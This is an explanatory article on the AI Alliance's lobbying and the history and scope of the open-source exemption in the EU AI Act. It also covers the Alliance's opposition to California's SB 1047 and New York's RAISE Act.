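# The AI Alliance and corporate lobbying for open-source exemptions in AI regulation

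## What the AI Alliance is and what it asks of governments

The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities, research bodies and non-profit groups that promotes the open development of artificial intelligence. IBM and Meta launched it on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, and by 2026 it had over 200 member organisations. Its members run technical projects, such as catalogues of datasets and safety tools. The Alliance has also lobbied against AI safety bills in California and New York, arguing that they would place the greatest burden on developers who release their models openly. The European Union's AI Act exempts some openly released models from some duties.

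### Open source, open weights and the AI Act

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can let other people download them, in which case the model has open weights. The licence for an open-weight model may still forbid certain uses, and the developer may keep the training data and code secret.

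Open source is a stricter standard. Software is open source if anyone may use, study, modify and share it, and its source code is available. People disagree about what counts as the source code of an AI model. The weights are enough to run a model and train it further, but they don't show what data it was trained on or how its developers filtered that data. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open source software, published an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires developers to grant the same four freedoms and to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't have to publish the data itself, since privacy and copyright law often prevent that, and some free-software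 advocates rejected the definition because it lacks this requirement. Many open-weight models still don't meet the definition, because their developers disclose little about the data or restrict use in the licence.

The AI Act became law in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, with heavier ones for the most powerful. The open-source exemption frees providers from some of these duties, within limits, if they release their AI under a free and open-source licence. Its reach depends heavily on what counts as open source, and the Alliance has never been keen to define the term.

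### The launch

The announcement came a day before EU negotiators were due to begin their final talks on the Act, as the Fortune newsletter covering the launch shows (Lazzaro, 2023, *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*). The AI Alliance's mixed membership included chip makers (AMD, Intel), large technology firms (Oracle, Dell, Sony), younger AI companies (Hugging Face, Stability AI), the Linux Foundation, CERN, NASA, the US National Science Foundation and many universities. Red Hat, which IBM owns, was a separate member.

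TechTarget's *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance to promote open AI* noted that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud division were missing from the alliance. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, gave TechTarget what he called the cynical reading, that Meta had missed its chance to lead in AI and was getting others to join it in a collective effort. Lazzaro thought the presence of CERN and the universities gave "some sense of balance". Both were giving first-day impressions. The division between the camps has since become less clear, at least on open weights. In July 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI joined IBM, Meta and 28 other signatories in asking US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026).

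The Alliance set itself six objectives:

- to build benchmarks, evaluation standards and a catalogue of vetted safety tools;
- to advance open foundation models, including multilingual and scientific ones;
- to support software for AI hardware;
- to fund skills and exploratory research;
- to produce educational material for the public and policymakers on "benefits, risks, solutions and precision regulation for AI";
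- to run initiatives and events that encourage open development.

Only the fifth touches on law, and the announcement does not define "precision regulation". IBM had been using the phrase since at least 2020. Its chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, explained it to the US Senate in May 2023 as regulating specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Nearly everything the Alliance has since told governments reflects that idea. The Alliance also planned to do more than the announcement's modest wording about education suggested. At the launch, Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, told TechTarget that a public policy and advocacy working group would follow.

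Lazzaro asked how the Alliance defined "open". Sriram Raghavan, a vice president of AI research at IBM, did not want to commit the Alliance to a view. He said a working group would form one and stressed that openness comes in gradations. Lazzaro was sceptical, noting that researchers had already disputed Meta's use of the term "open source" for its Llama 2 model, and suggested that Meta wanted to change the ideals of open source.

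### The Open Innovation Principles

The gradations reappear in the AI Alliance's Open Innovation Principles, a short statement under six headings.

*Openness and Access* contains the one direct request to lawmakers, that governments should encourage open innovation and not place "disproportionate regulatory burdens" on it. This could mean that a rule should not weigh more heavily on open developers than on closed ones, for instance by requiring control over copies that an open developer no longer holds. It could also mean that open developers should have lighter duties than everyone else, which is what an exemption gives them. Under the same heading is a call for researchers, developers and deployers (the businesses that put a model to use) to have access to the materials they need to run, repair and improve models.

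Under *Selection and Choice*, the Alliance wants a broad range of models, datasets and tools to be available. It leaves developers to decide how open to be, but encourages them to choose the highest level of openness and compliance that suits the needs and context of their project.

*Safety and Security* spreads responsibility across model developers, deployers and users. It asks developers to allow outside scrutiny "where possible" and calls for investment in safety education. Shared responsibility later became the Alliance's main argument against bills that placed duties on developers.

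*Privacy and Transparency* urges research into bias, discrimination and threats to privacy, and praises transparency throughout development. It adds that "degrees of openness will naturally emerge" depending on what makes sense for each contributor. *Economy and Development* says openness increases competition, gives users more choice and leaves more room for startups. *Societal Impact and Diverse Viewpoints* asks that policymakers, regulators and users have a voice in how AI develops, and that socially beneficial applications receive support.

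The principles do not define open source, so a company that publishes weights under a restrictive licence and keeps its data secret can endorse all of them. The omission suits a broad coalition but is awkward for lawmakers, who have to specify which releases qualify for lighter treatment.

### A charity and a trade association

For its first year and a half, the Alliance was a loose collaboration. On 20 June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two non-profits. One is a research and education charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, and the other is a trade association under section 501(c)(6) for advocacy, policy and industry standards. The Alliance has published several names for the trade association, including the Open Source AI Association and the AI Alliance Association (the Association).

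US law lets a 501(c)(3) charity lobby only as a minor part of its work and bars it from taking sides in elections. A 501(c)(6) association may make lobbying its main business, provided the lobbying serves its members' common interests. According to an AI Alliance help page, donations to the charity are typically tax-deductible and donations to the Association are not. In June 2026 the AI Alliance still listed "advocacy" among the charity's purposes, so the two organisations' roles are not fully separate.

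Joining the charity is free, though members are expected to contribute time, talent or other resources to at least one project. Companies pay to join the Association. On an older AI Alliance price list, annual dues were $1,250 for firms with fewer than 100 employees, $15,000 for medium-sized ones, $50,000 for those with 1,000 or more, and $75,000 for "anchor" members, who joined by invitation and got a seat on the programme steering committee. The AI Alliance has since renamed the tiers and lists no prices on the newer page. Platinum members get a seat on the policy steering committee, Gold members get a vote for the policy committee, and Silver and start-up members get basic benefits such as working groups, publicity and events. Companies that pay more therefore get a more direct say over policy, as is common in trade associations. Even the old top price is trivial for a company the size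 of Meta or IBM.

On the same page the Association describes its opponents as "well-organized and well-funded" and warns of "a major threat" that regulation could block open source models. Dues are to fund four lines of work through 2026 and 2027:

- a public campaign with media coverage, expert voices and sign-on letters;
- published explainers on key topics;
- briefings for Congress, the administration and federal agencies;
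- a policy framework modelled on the "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce".

The last is the Clinton administration's 1997 paper, which held that the private sector should lead on the internet and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. Its use as a model suggests that the Association hopes for a similar approach to AI. The briefings are for US federal bodies, but the Alliance also works in Europe, where its regional lead, Agata Ferretti of IBM Research in Zurich, deals with EU policy and standards bodies.

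The leadership of the two bodies has changed. In June 2025, each board was to have two co-chairs, Annunziata of IBM and a Meta representative whom the Alliance did not name. In April 2026, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still listed the Meta seats as "To be announced", and by June it no longer listed them. In August, the page showed nobody from Meta on either board and only Annunziata on the Association's. By late November, it no longer listed him on either.

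| Date | Charity's board | Association's board |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Annunziata (IBM) and an unnamed Meta representative as co-chairs; BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, ETH Zurich | Annunziata and an unnamed Meta representative as co-chairs; Aitomatic, ServiceNow |
| April 2026 | Annunziata, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons; Meta and ETH Zurich "To be announced" | Annunziata, Aitomatic, ServiceNow; Meta "To be announced" |
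| June 2026 | Annunziata, Aitomatic, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons | Annunziata, Aitomatic, BrightQuery |
| August 2026 | Annunziata as chairman, Aitomatic, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, Yann LeCun (AMI Labs) | Annunziata |
| Late November 2026 | Aitomatic, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, LeCun | No names |

The Alliance gave no reason for any of this. The blank under the Association in November may be a fault in the page, since the heading is still there. The Association's membership page, which advertises an event for autumn 2026, still lists Meta as a member, so the empty seat does not show that Meta has left. Meta co-founded the Alliance and was to co-chair both bodies, but none of these pages ever named the person who would do so.

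The charity's largest effort is Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance launched in 2026 as a platform for institutions in different countries to train a shared open model while each keeps control of its own data. LeCun, who left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, is its chief science adviser. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry Gains Momentum for Sovereign AI During UN General Assembly Week* (2026) announced the completion of the first technical milestone that September.

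### SB 1047 in California

The Alliance makes specific requests in its responses to state bills. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. It covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as so advanced that "they are not yet known to exist". Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers. The large technology companies said little about that provision, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

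The shutdown duty worried open developers because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but not the copies that strangers have downloaded. Critics also feared liability for what customers did with a model after modifying it, as Fortune (2024) reported. In May 2024 the Alliance objected that the bill would penalise companies for opening up their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Non-profits were worried as well as large companies. Mozilla (2024) filed comments on the bill with Hugging Face and another non-profit, the research group EleutherAI, and later warned of "serious harms" to the open-source ecosystem.

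Wiener called his proposal a "light touch, basic safety bill", and he amended it. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reports that he clarified that developers need only shut down models in their own possession, and that they are not responsible for an open model once somebody has altered it so much that it is effectively a different one. Those changes answered the two most specific complaints. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August. In a statement favouring a veto, the AI Alliance said it still had the concerns it had raised in May, that the bill would burden open-source development, reduce startups' access to advanced models and increase dependence on proprietary systems. It did not mention the amendments or identify which provisions were still a problem, so the statement is hard to assess as anything more than a declaration of opposition.

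Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. He then consulted a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published a draft report in March 2025.

The response, the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, is the fullest statement of its general position. The Alliance asked the group to explain why California needed new AI rules when existing laws could often be enough. It argued for regulating uses, giving the example of a model that might summarise either a restaurant menu or a patient's symptoms, where the risk lies in the second use. The Alliance therefore wanted each party to handle the risks it is best placed to understand, without developers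 having to "micromanage" what deployers do.

The Alliance also cited the EU as a precedent. It conceded that the technical community was still debating what openness means for AI models, asserted that open-weight models rival closed ones in performance, and wrote that the AI Act "recognizes this fact" by exempting open source models. That is a strange reading, because a model qualifies for the exemption through its licence and what its developer publishes. Strong performance can only count against it, since the Act withholds the exemption for general-purpose models from those capable enough to be classed as having "systemic risk", its most demanding category. The passage also treats open weights and open source as the same, although the difference between them determines who qualifies. California later enacted a transparency law for frontier models, SB 53, in autumn 2025, which Representative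 Doris Matsui (2025) called the first of its kind.

### The RAISE Act in New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act put similar duties on the largest developers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied chiefly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers had to write and publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. They also could not release a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through means such as chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

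On 10 June 2025 the Association wrote to the leaders of both chambers with three main objections to the bill (AI Alliance, 2025). First, it argued that developers of open models cannot foresee or prevent misuse, because deployers control how people use the technology, so the bill would be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open source models in New York. Second, it said startups would then lose free models and pay for closed ones. Third, it called the amount of computation an arbitrary measure of danger, since smaller and more efficient models already compete with the largest.

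The third objection has some merit, and it would apply equally to the AI Act, which also uses a computing threshold. The first is weaker, because the Association complained of an "indefinite range" of downstream uses when the release ban concerned a short list of catastrophes. The Association also treats the fact that nobody can recall open weights as a reason not to hold the developer responsible after release, but it may also be a legislator's best reason to require checks beforehand. IBM and Meta later conceded the premise when they signed the July 2026 declaration, which acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because they are beyond the developer's control once released.

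The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, defended the bill as requiring basic protocols against severe risks. In one New York State Senate release, they pointed to the risk that AI could help people develop bioweapons and automate crime. In another, they cited the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international panel of experts, on hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI. Several trade groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Business Software Alliance, opposed the bill, as the Association did. In a joint letter on the website of the R Street Institute (2025), a think tank, they asked for rules against specific misuse instead of broad regulation of models.

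From 23 November 2025, while the bill awaited the governor's decision, the Alliance also ran ads titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". Hayden Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, used figures from Meta's Ad Library to estimate that the ads probably cost $17,000 to $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. Field asked the universities on the membership list whether they knew of the campaign, and none commented. A university can belong to the charity without joining the Association, so its name on that list is poor evidence that it backed the lobbying.

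Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten version of the bill in December 2025. It kept the duties on safety plans and incident reports but lowered the fines. It also dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, the clause that most threatened open releases. The Alliance had pushed for a weaker bill, but so had much of the industry, and Field does not separate the Alliance's influence from theirs. The American Prospect reported that the law remained in place in 2026 despite an executive order from President Trump aimed at blocking state AI regulation.

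## Who lobbied for the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

Members of the European Parliament had drafted an open-source exemption by March 2023, more than eight months before IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, and its scope changed repeatedly until December 2023. Non-profits and smaller companies lobbied to be able to publish models for research, Meta lobbied to exempt openly licensed models from the main duties altogether, and Google and Microsoft mostly lobbied on other parts of the law.

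### Parliament adds an exemption

An EU law begins as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each adopt their own version, and the three institutions then settle the final text in negotiations called the trilogue. Neither the Commission's 2021 proposal nor the Council's December 2022 version exempted open source, according to *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) by Open Future, a European think tank that promotes openness in digital policy.

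The Commission's proposal hardly needed an exemption, because it regulated AI systems in particular uses and placed no duties on a developer who merely published a model. The Council then widened the scope to "general purpose AI systems", expressly including open source software, and applied many of the high-risk requirements to them. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a July 2023 paper by six organisations, traces this change. The change explains much of the lobbying, because people who gave models away could now be regulated for the models themselves.

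After ChatGPT launched in late 2022, Parliament's negotiators went further and drafted duties for general-purpose models themselves, along with an open-source exemption. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting platform, was already lobbying for an exemption. According to GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, the company had taken part in the debate since 2021 and recommended a "tailored exemption" to Parliament. In a speech to policymakers in Brussels, GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, also argued for exempting developers.

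In April 2023 GitHub and seven other organisations wrote to Parliament's negotiators. The letter, Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*, also carried the names of Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons, Wikimedia, OpenForum Europe and LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets for training AI. The organisations attached the draft exemption as it stood on 23 March. It covered "Free and Open Source AI components", meaning software, models and data, unless a provider used them in a system that was high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. Its last sentence excluded general-purpose models from the exemption.

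The signatories wanted that sentence removed and wrote that earlier drafts had not limited the exemption in this way. They accepted that commercially deployed and high-risk systems should face the Act's requirements. Their main example was EleutherAI, which had released 154 versions of each of 16 models so that researchers could study how models change during training. Under the draft, the group might have had to make nearly 2,500 entries in an EU database, although it did not deploy the models itself.

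Parliament kept the sentence. In the text it adopted in June 2023, Article 2(5e) exempted open-source components but not foundation models, and Article 28b imposed duties on foundation models whether or not they had an open-source licence. The accompanying recitals, which explain a law but are not binding rules, were more generous:

- Recital 12a exempted open-source components that nobody supplied commercially, apart from those in regulated systems.
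- Under Recital 12b, developing components collaboratively or posting them in an open repository did not count as placing them on the market.
- Recital 12c relieved their developers of any duty to help companies that later built them into products.

It was therefore unclear whether someone who only uploaded a foundation model to a repository had to comply with Article 28b, and the April letter had failed on its main point. Open Future pointed out the contradiction in May, when Parliament's committees approved the text, and doubted that the exemption covered much beyond components that do nothing on their own.

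### The coalition's July paper and Stability AI's amendments

Six of the eight signatories tried again once the trilogue had begun. GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future published their joint paper on 26 July, as Open Future (2023) announced. They made five requests:

- define "AI components";
- confirm that developing open-source components and sharing them in public repositories does not trigger the Act's requirements;
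- have the planned AI Office work with open-source developers;
- let researchers test systems in real-world conditions, within limits;
- set proportionate duties for foundation models.

In their last and most detailed request, EleutherAI and its co-signatories argued that a volunteer project could not run the quality management system that Article 28b required, because such systems depend on a finished product and staff who know the law. They said it could not easily log the energy its training consumed if somebody else owned the computers. Parliament also wanted providers to keep documentation for ten years, and a loose group of volunteers might not last that long. EleutherAI had worked for nearly three years without being a legal entity.

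They proposed baseline duties on risk assessment, data governance, documentation and transparency for all foundation models on the market or in service, rather than a blanket exemption. Models that companies deployed commercially or that crossed some threshold would have heavier duties. This position was more moderate than the April letter's. But under their second request, a model in a public repository might not count as being on the market, so even the baseline duties might not apply to it.

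In *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue*, Mozilla also urged negotiators to account for the "special nature and benefits" of openly licensed AI. Law and Krier (2023), in *Open-source provisions for large models in the AI Act*, argued for a "new settlement" for open-source foundation models. Both worked at Google DeepMind, but their paper is not evidence of Google's lobbying position. Bas (2023), in *RCG Position Paper AI Act Trilogue*, opposed an open-source exemption for the most advanced models. He wrote for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation concerned with global catastrophic risks.

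Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, proposed its own amendments after meeting EU institutions over the summer. *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models* set them out beside Parliament's wording. The company wanted a narrower definition of "foundation model" and a rule that free and open sharing would not count as making a model available on the market unless it was part of a commercial activity. It also wanted the Article 28b duties to apply only to models deployed, or meant for deployment, in high-risk systems or other systems of concern. Open models released commercially for low-risk uses would have had to follow only the Act's general principles, such as human oversight and fairness, for which Parliament had set a "best efforts" standard.

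Stability AI justified this by contrasting an independent researcher who shares an improved model with a "sophisticated corporate actor" releasing a powerful one. But its amendments would also have let a company release a large open model commercially and avoid Article 28b, provided it intended the model for low-risk applications. The coalition's July proposal was stricter, because commercial deployment alone would have brought the heavier duties.

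### Meta's 134-page document

Meta made the broadest request. In September 2023 it sent EU governments a 134-page document that included a proposal, "Compromise position 1", to exempt openly licensed foundation models from the foundation-model duties. Parliament had expressly applied those duties to open-source models three months earlier, so Meta was asking governments to get that decision reversed.

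Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU law, obtained lobbying papers from the Swedish government through freedom-of-information requests. Its *Byte by byte* describes how Meta modelled its document on the table that trilogue negotiators use, which has a column for each of the three institutions' positions and a fourth for the draft agreement. Meta copied the first three columns and put "Meta's suggestion" in the fourth, with new wording for dozens of articles and a justification for each change. An official who agreed with Meta could have pasted its wording straight into the negotiators' table. The group argues that only an organisation with several full-time lobbyists could produce such a document, which seems right. By comparison, the July paper from six organisations made recommendations on five points.

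Most of what Meta wanted applied to all foundation models, not only open-source ones. The company objected to disclosing copyrighted training material, arguing that the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright", and to reporting the models' environmental impact. Google and Microsoft made similar objections. Meta also stood to gain from "Compromise position 1". Parliament had put both duties in Article 28b, so the compromise would have removed them for openly licensed models even if governments refused to drop them for everyone.

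How much this would have helped Meta depended on which licences counted as open, since the licence for its Llama 2 model restricted some uses. Jordan Maris, who later worked on EU policy for the Open Source Initiative, described the debate in Brussels in a forum reply under the Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*. He wrote that "a certain big tech company" had offered lawmakers a simple answer, that open source AI means open weights. According to Maris, this appealed to lawmakers because it removed their legal worries about publishing training data. He did not name the company, but he also complained that Llama was even more restrictive than an ordinary open-weight model.

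### Mistral and the French government

Mistral AI, a French start-up founded in May 2023, was influential despite having only 18 employees when Corporate Europe Observatory wrote about it. It had raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding, and the French government hoped it would produce a European rival to ChatGPT. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and a co-founding adviser to Mistral, wrote that the Act's foundation-model provisions would in effect prohibit European large language models. He also helped initiate an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability.

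The French government took much the same position. In November, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. But the three governments' position may have been less absolute. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, compared the negotiating positions on 1 December and found that the three governments' proposal, like Parliament's, focused on transparency requirements.

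None of these arguments was specifically about open source. Mistral published open-weight models and would have benefited from an exemption, but weaker duties for all foundation models would have helped it just as much, and would also have helped OpenAI and every other closed developer. Google and Microsoft also sought relief that did not depend on whether a model was open. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) urged negotiators to reject a special tier for general-purpose systems used at large scale. Microsoft wanted the law to cover only the most capable models, while its subsidiary GitHub lobbied for open-source developers.

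### The December compromise

The negotiators had been moving towards different duties for different classes of model since early October. At that month's first trilogue meetings the Commission suggested basic good practice for foundation models and further obligations for some of them. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) noted that this proposal resembled the coalition's July paper.

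Parliament had refused to exempt open-source models, but a compromise text dated 6 December added the exemption. Under Article 2(x) of *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a model qualified if it had a free and open-source licence and its developer published the weights and information on its architecture and use. The developer would not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies building on the model. It would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, and developers of systemic-risk models would keep their additional duties. The next day, Reuters reported that the legislation would largely exempt open-source AI, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s AI Legislation Exempts Open-Source Models*.

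The draft also kept, in brackets, an older exemption that Article 2(x) was to replace. The older version exempted open models from every duty in the list except one at "paragraph 1(e)". That point no longer existed, and the draft had a note in its place that a provision on watermarking had moved elsewhere. If the lettering had not changed, the older version also exempted open models from the copyright duties, which would mean the negotiators narrowed the exemption at the last moment.

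The requests and texts compare as follows:

| Text or request | What an openly licensed foundation model would still have to meet |
|---|---|
| Coalition letter, April 2023 | Nothing, unless part of a commercial, high-risk or otherwise regulated system |
| Parliament, June 2023 | All of Article 28b |
| Coalition paper, July 2023 | Baseline duties once on the market or in service; more if commercially deployed or above a threshold |
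| Stability AI, 2023 | General principles once on the market; Article 28b if meant for high-risk systems |
| Meta, September 2023 | None of the foundation-model duties |
| Compromise, December 2023 | Copyright policy and training summary; extra duties for systemic-risk models |

Nobody got quite what they had asked for. Meta wanted a wider exemption than it received, and it disliked the copyright duties that survived. The coalition got its tiers, but Open Future, one of the groups that had lobbied for open-source developers, thought the exemption that came with them went too far. In Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), published a week after the deal, Paul Keller argued that any well-run open-source project normally produces documentation, so lifting the documentation duty helped such projects very little. He argued that the exemption would instead let open models be less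 transparent than proprietary ones and tempt companies to adopt open licences while violating their spirit.

### Who created the exemption

In the same forum reply, Maris wrote that he "was responsible for creating an exemption for Open Source AI" in the Act while he worked for the EU, before he joined the Open Source Initiative. He did not name his post or the draft. His account fits the initiative's April 2025 letter to the Commission, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement*, which credits Parliament with adding the exemption. Both statements come from the same organisation, but Open Future's May 2023 analysis of the drafts independently traces the first exemption to Parliament.

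If Maris is right, an EU insider wrote at least the first version of the exemption. Lobbyists could still have influenced it, since officials often consult outside proposals when drafting and GitHub had sent Parliament its own. It would also be unclear who extended the exemption to general-purpose models during the trilogue.

A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum, in *Case-in-Point*, thought it no coincidence that the exemption appeared after Meta, and very likely Mistral, had stepped up their lobbying in Europe. This is a guess, and the dates count against it for the exemption Parliament drafted in March 2023, before Mistral existed and six months before Meta's 134-page document. It is more plausible for the December extension to models, which came after both companies had lobbied governments. But the coalition had wanted relief for open models since April, so we cannot tell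 from the timing whose arguments persuaded the negotiators.

### Meetings and spending

Corporate Europe Observatory found that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023, 185 of them with companies or trade associations. About one in ten was with civil society. March was the busiest month, with 67 meetings, when Parliament was debating duties for general-purpose AI. The counts use MEPs' disclosures collected by Parltrack, a project that tracks the European Parliament. Corporate Europe Observatory counted a meeting as being about AI if the title or a related field mentioned AI in any language, then sorted the lobbyists by type.

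The imbalance was greater at the Commission. Senior officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google had ten meetings with commissioners or their staff, nearly as many as all civil society groups together. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had the most meetings in Parliament.

These figures are good evidence of unequal access, but weak evidence about lobbying for the open-source exemption. They cover every subject in the AI Act, and an industry meeting could be with Google or with a small company that publishes open models. The Parliament data also end on 12 October, eight weeks before negotiators agreed on the exemption for models. MEPs held 225 of the 277 meetings before Parliament's vote in June, and Parliament's text still bound open foundation models. Google and Microsoft, the companies at the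 top of the list, were not the most vocal supporters of an open-source exemption.

Spending figures have a similar limitation. SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, reports in *Innovation or irrelevance* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules. SOMO did not separate out spending on the AI Act or the exemption, and the Act was already law by 2025. The figure does show that the largest firms can afford to keep lobbying while officials work out how to apply the Act.

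### The Alliance and IBM

The Alliance launched a day before the date on the compromise text. It cannot have lobbied as a public coalition for Parliament's exemption, and it had almost no time to influence the final wording, which replaced an earlier exemption for models.

The date does not rule out that the founders coordinated before they went public. Several of them, including Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI, had lobbied separately and asked for noticeably different rules. The founders may have chosen the eve of the final talks to influence them, or the timing may have been a coincidence.

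Meta's document is not evidence of what IBM wanted. IBM had an early voice in EU policy through the expert group on AI that the Commission set up in 2018. According to SOMO, 37 of the group's 56 experts represented the technology industry. IBM's "precision regulation" resembled Microsoft's request to the Commission in March 2023 for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Taken literally, that approach would relieve developers of both open and closed models of model-level duties, so an open-source exemption from those duties would make little difference.

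## What the exemption covers and which models qualify

The AI Act has separate open-source exemptions for AI systems, such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants (Article 2(12)), and for the general-purpose models that such systems run on (Articles 53(2) and 54(6)). A provider whose model qualifies does not have to write technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Systemic-risk models get no exemption. Under the Commission's interpretation, IBM's Granite models qualify and Meta's Llama models do not.

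### Open-source systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the entire Act, unless they are high-risk, banned under Article 5, or covered by Article 50. Article 50 requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with a machine and to mark AI-generated content.

Nearly all of the Act's duties for systems fall under one of those exceptions, however, so the exemption removes few of them. An open-source chatbot still has to comply with Article 50, and an open-source tool for screening job applicants has to meet the same requirements as a commercial one. The main duty the exemption does remove is in Article 4, on the AI literacy of staff, and the European Union softened it in 2026 so that companies need only "take measures to support" literacy. The law firm Orrick similarly warns developers in *The EU AI Act* (2024) that an open-source licence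 may not free them from the Act.

### Which models have duties in the first place

Many open models need no exemption because they are too small to count as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission allows for exceptions, so a model above that threshold may not qualify and one below it may.

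The EleutherAI research models that open-source groups used as their main example when lobbying Parliament fall below the Commission's threshold, so they don't need the exemption. EleutherAI trained the largest, which had 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this model took about 2 × 10^22 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

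The coalition did less well on repositories. In its July 2023 paper, it asked lawmakers to confirm that posting a model in a public repository would not trigger the Act's requirements. The European Commission (2025) instead says in its guidelines that a developer who uploads a general-purpose model for download places it on the EU market, even if somebody else runs the repository. But the Act's definition covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free, so a university or a group of volunteers could argue that its model is not on the market. The legal study *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* lists non-commercial models, open-source models and fine-tuning among the possible loopholes in these rules.

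People who adapt an open model rarely become its provider. The Commission's rough test is that they do if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, their documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification.

### The duties lifted and the duties that remain

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties, and Article 54 adds one for providers outside the EU. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, and Article 54(6), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, divide them as follows for a qualifying open model:

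- The provider does not need to keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the Commission department that enforces these rules) and national authorities.
- It does not need to prepare documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems.
- If it is based outside the EU, it does not need to appoint a representative there.
- It does need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect publishers and artists who have opted out of text and data mining.
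- It does need to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, on the AI Office's template.

The recitals explain the exemption. Recital 102 treats an open model as highly transparent if its weights and information on its architecture and use are public, so extra paperwork would add little. The duties on training data and copyright remain because weights do not show what data went into a model or whether the developer respected copyright. Under Recital 104, an open licence is also not a sufficient reason to exempt a model that presents a systemic risk.

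The first part of this reasoning is only partly convincing. The documentation for regulators covers testing, computing resources and energy consumption, and the documentation for other companies covers where the training data came from and how the developer selected it. A developer can publish its weights and describe the architecture without disclosing any of this. Paul Keller complains that the exemption could therefore leave open models less transparent than proprietary ones. That is a fair description of the legal minimum, although many open developers publish far more.

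Providers of systemic-risk models have all five duties and several more. They must also notify the Commission, test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and misuse. Once an open model is released, its weights are public, so protecting them from theft makes little sense and testing before release matters more.

### The dispute over the licence

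The Act refers to a "free and open-source licence" without listing which licences qualify. Meta called Llama open source, and by 2025 some of the Act's drafters were worried that the Commission would accept that label.

*Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025), hosted by the Open Source Initiative, is a letter of 10 April 2025 from 31 MEPs to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The MEPs wanted the Commission to clarify that models like Llama are not open source under the Act. Eighteen of them were Socialists, and the others, including Axel Voss, ranged from the Left to the centre-right. The signatories included Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

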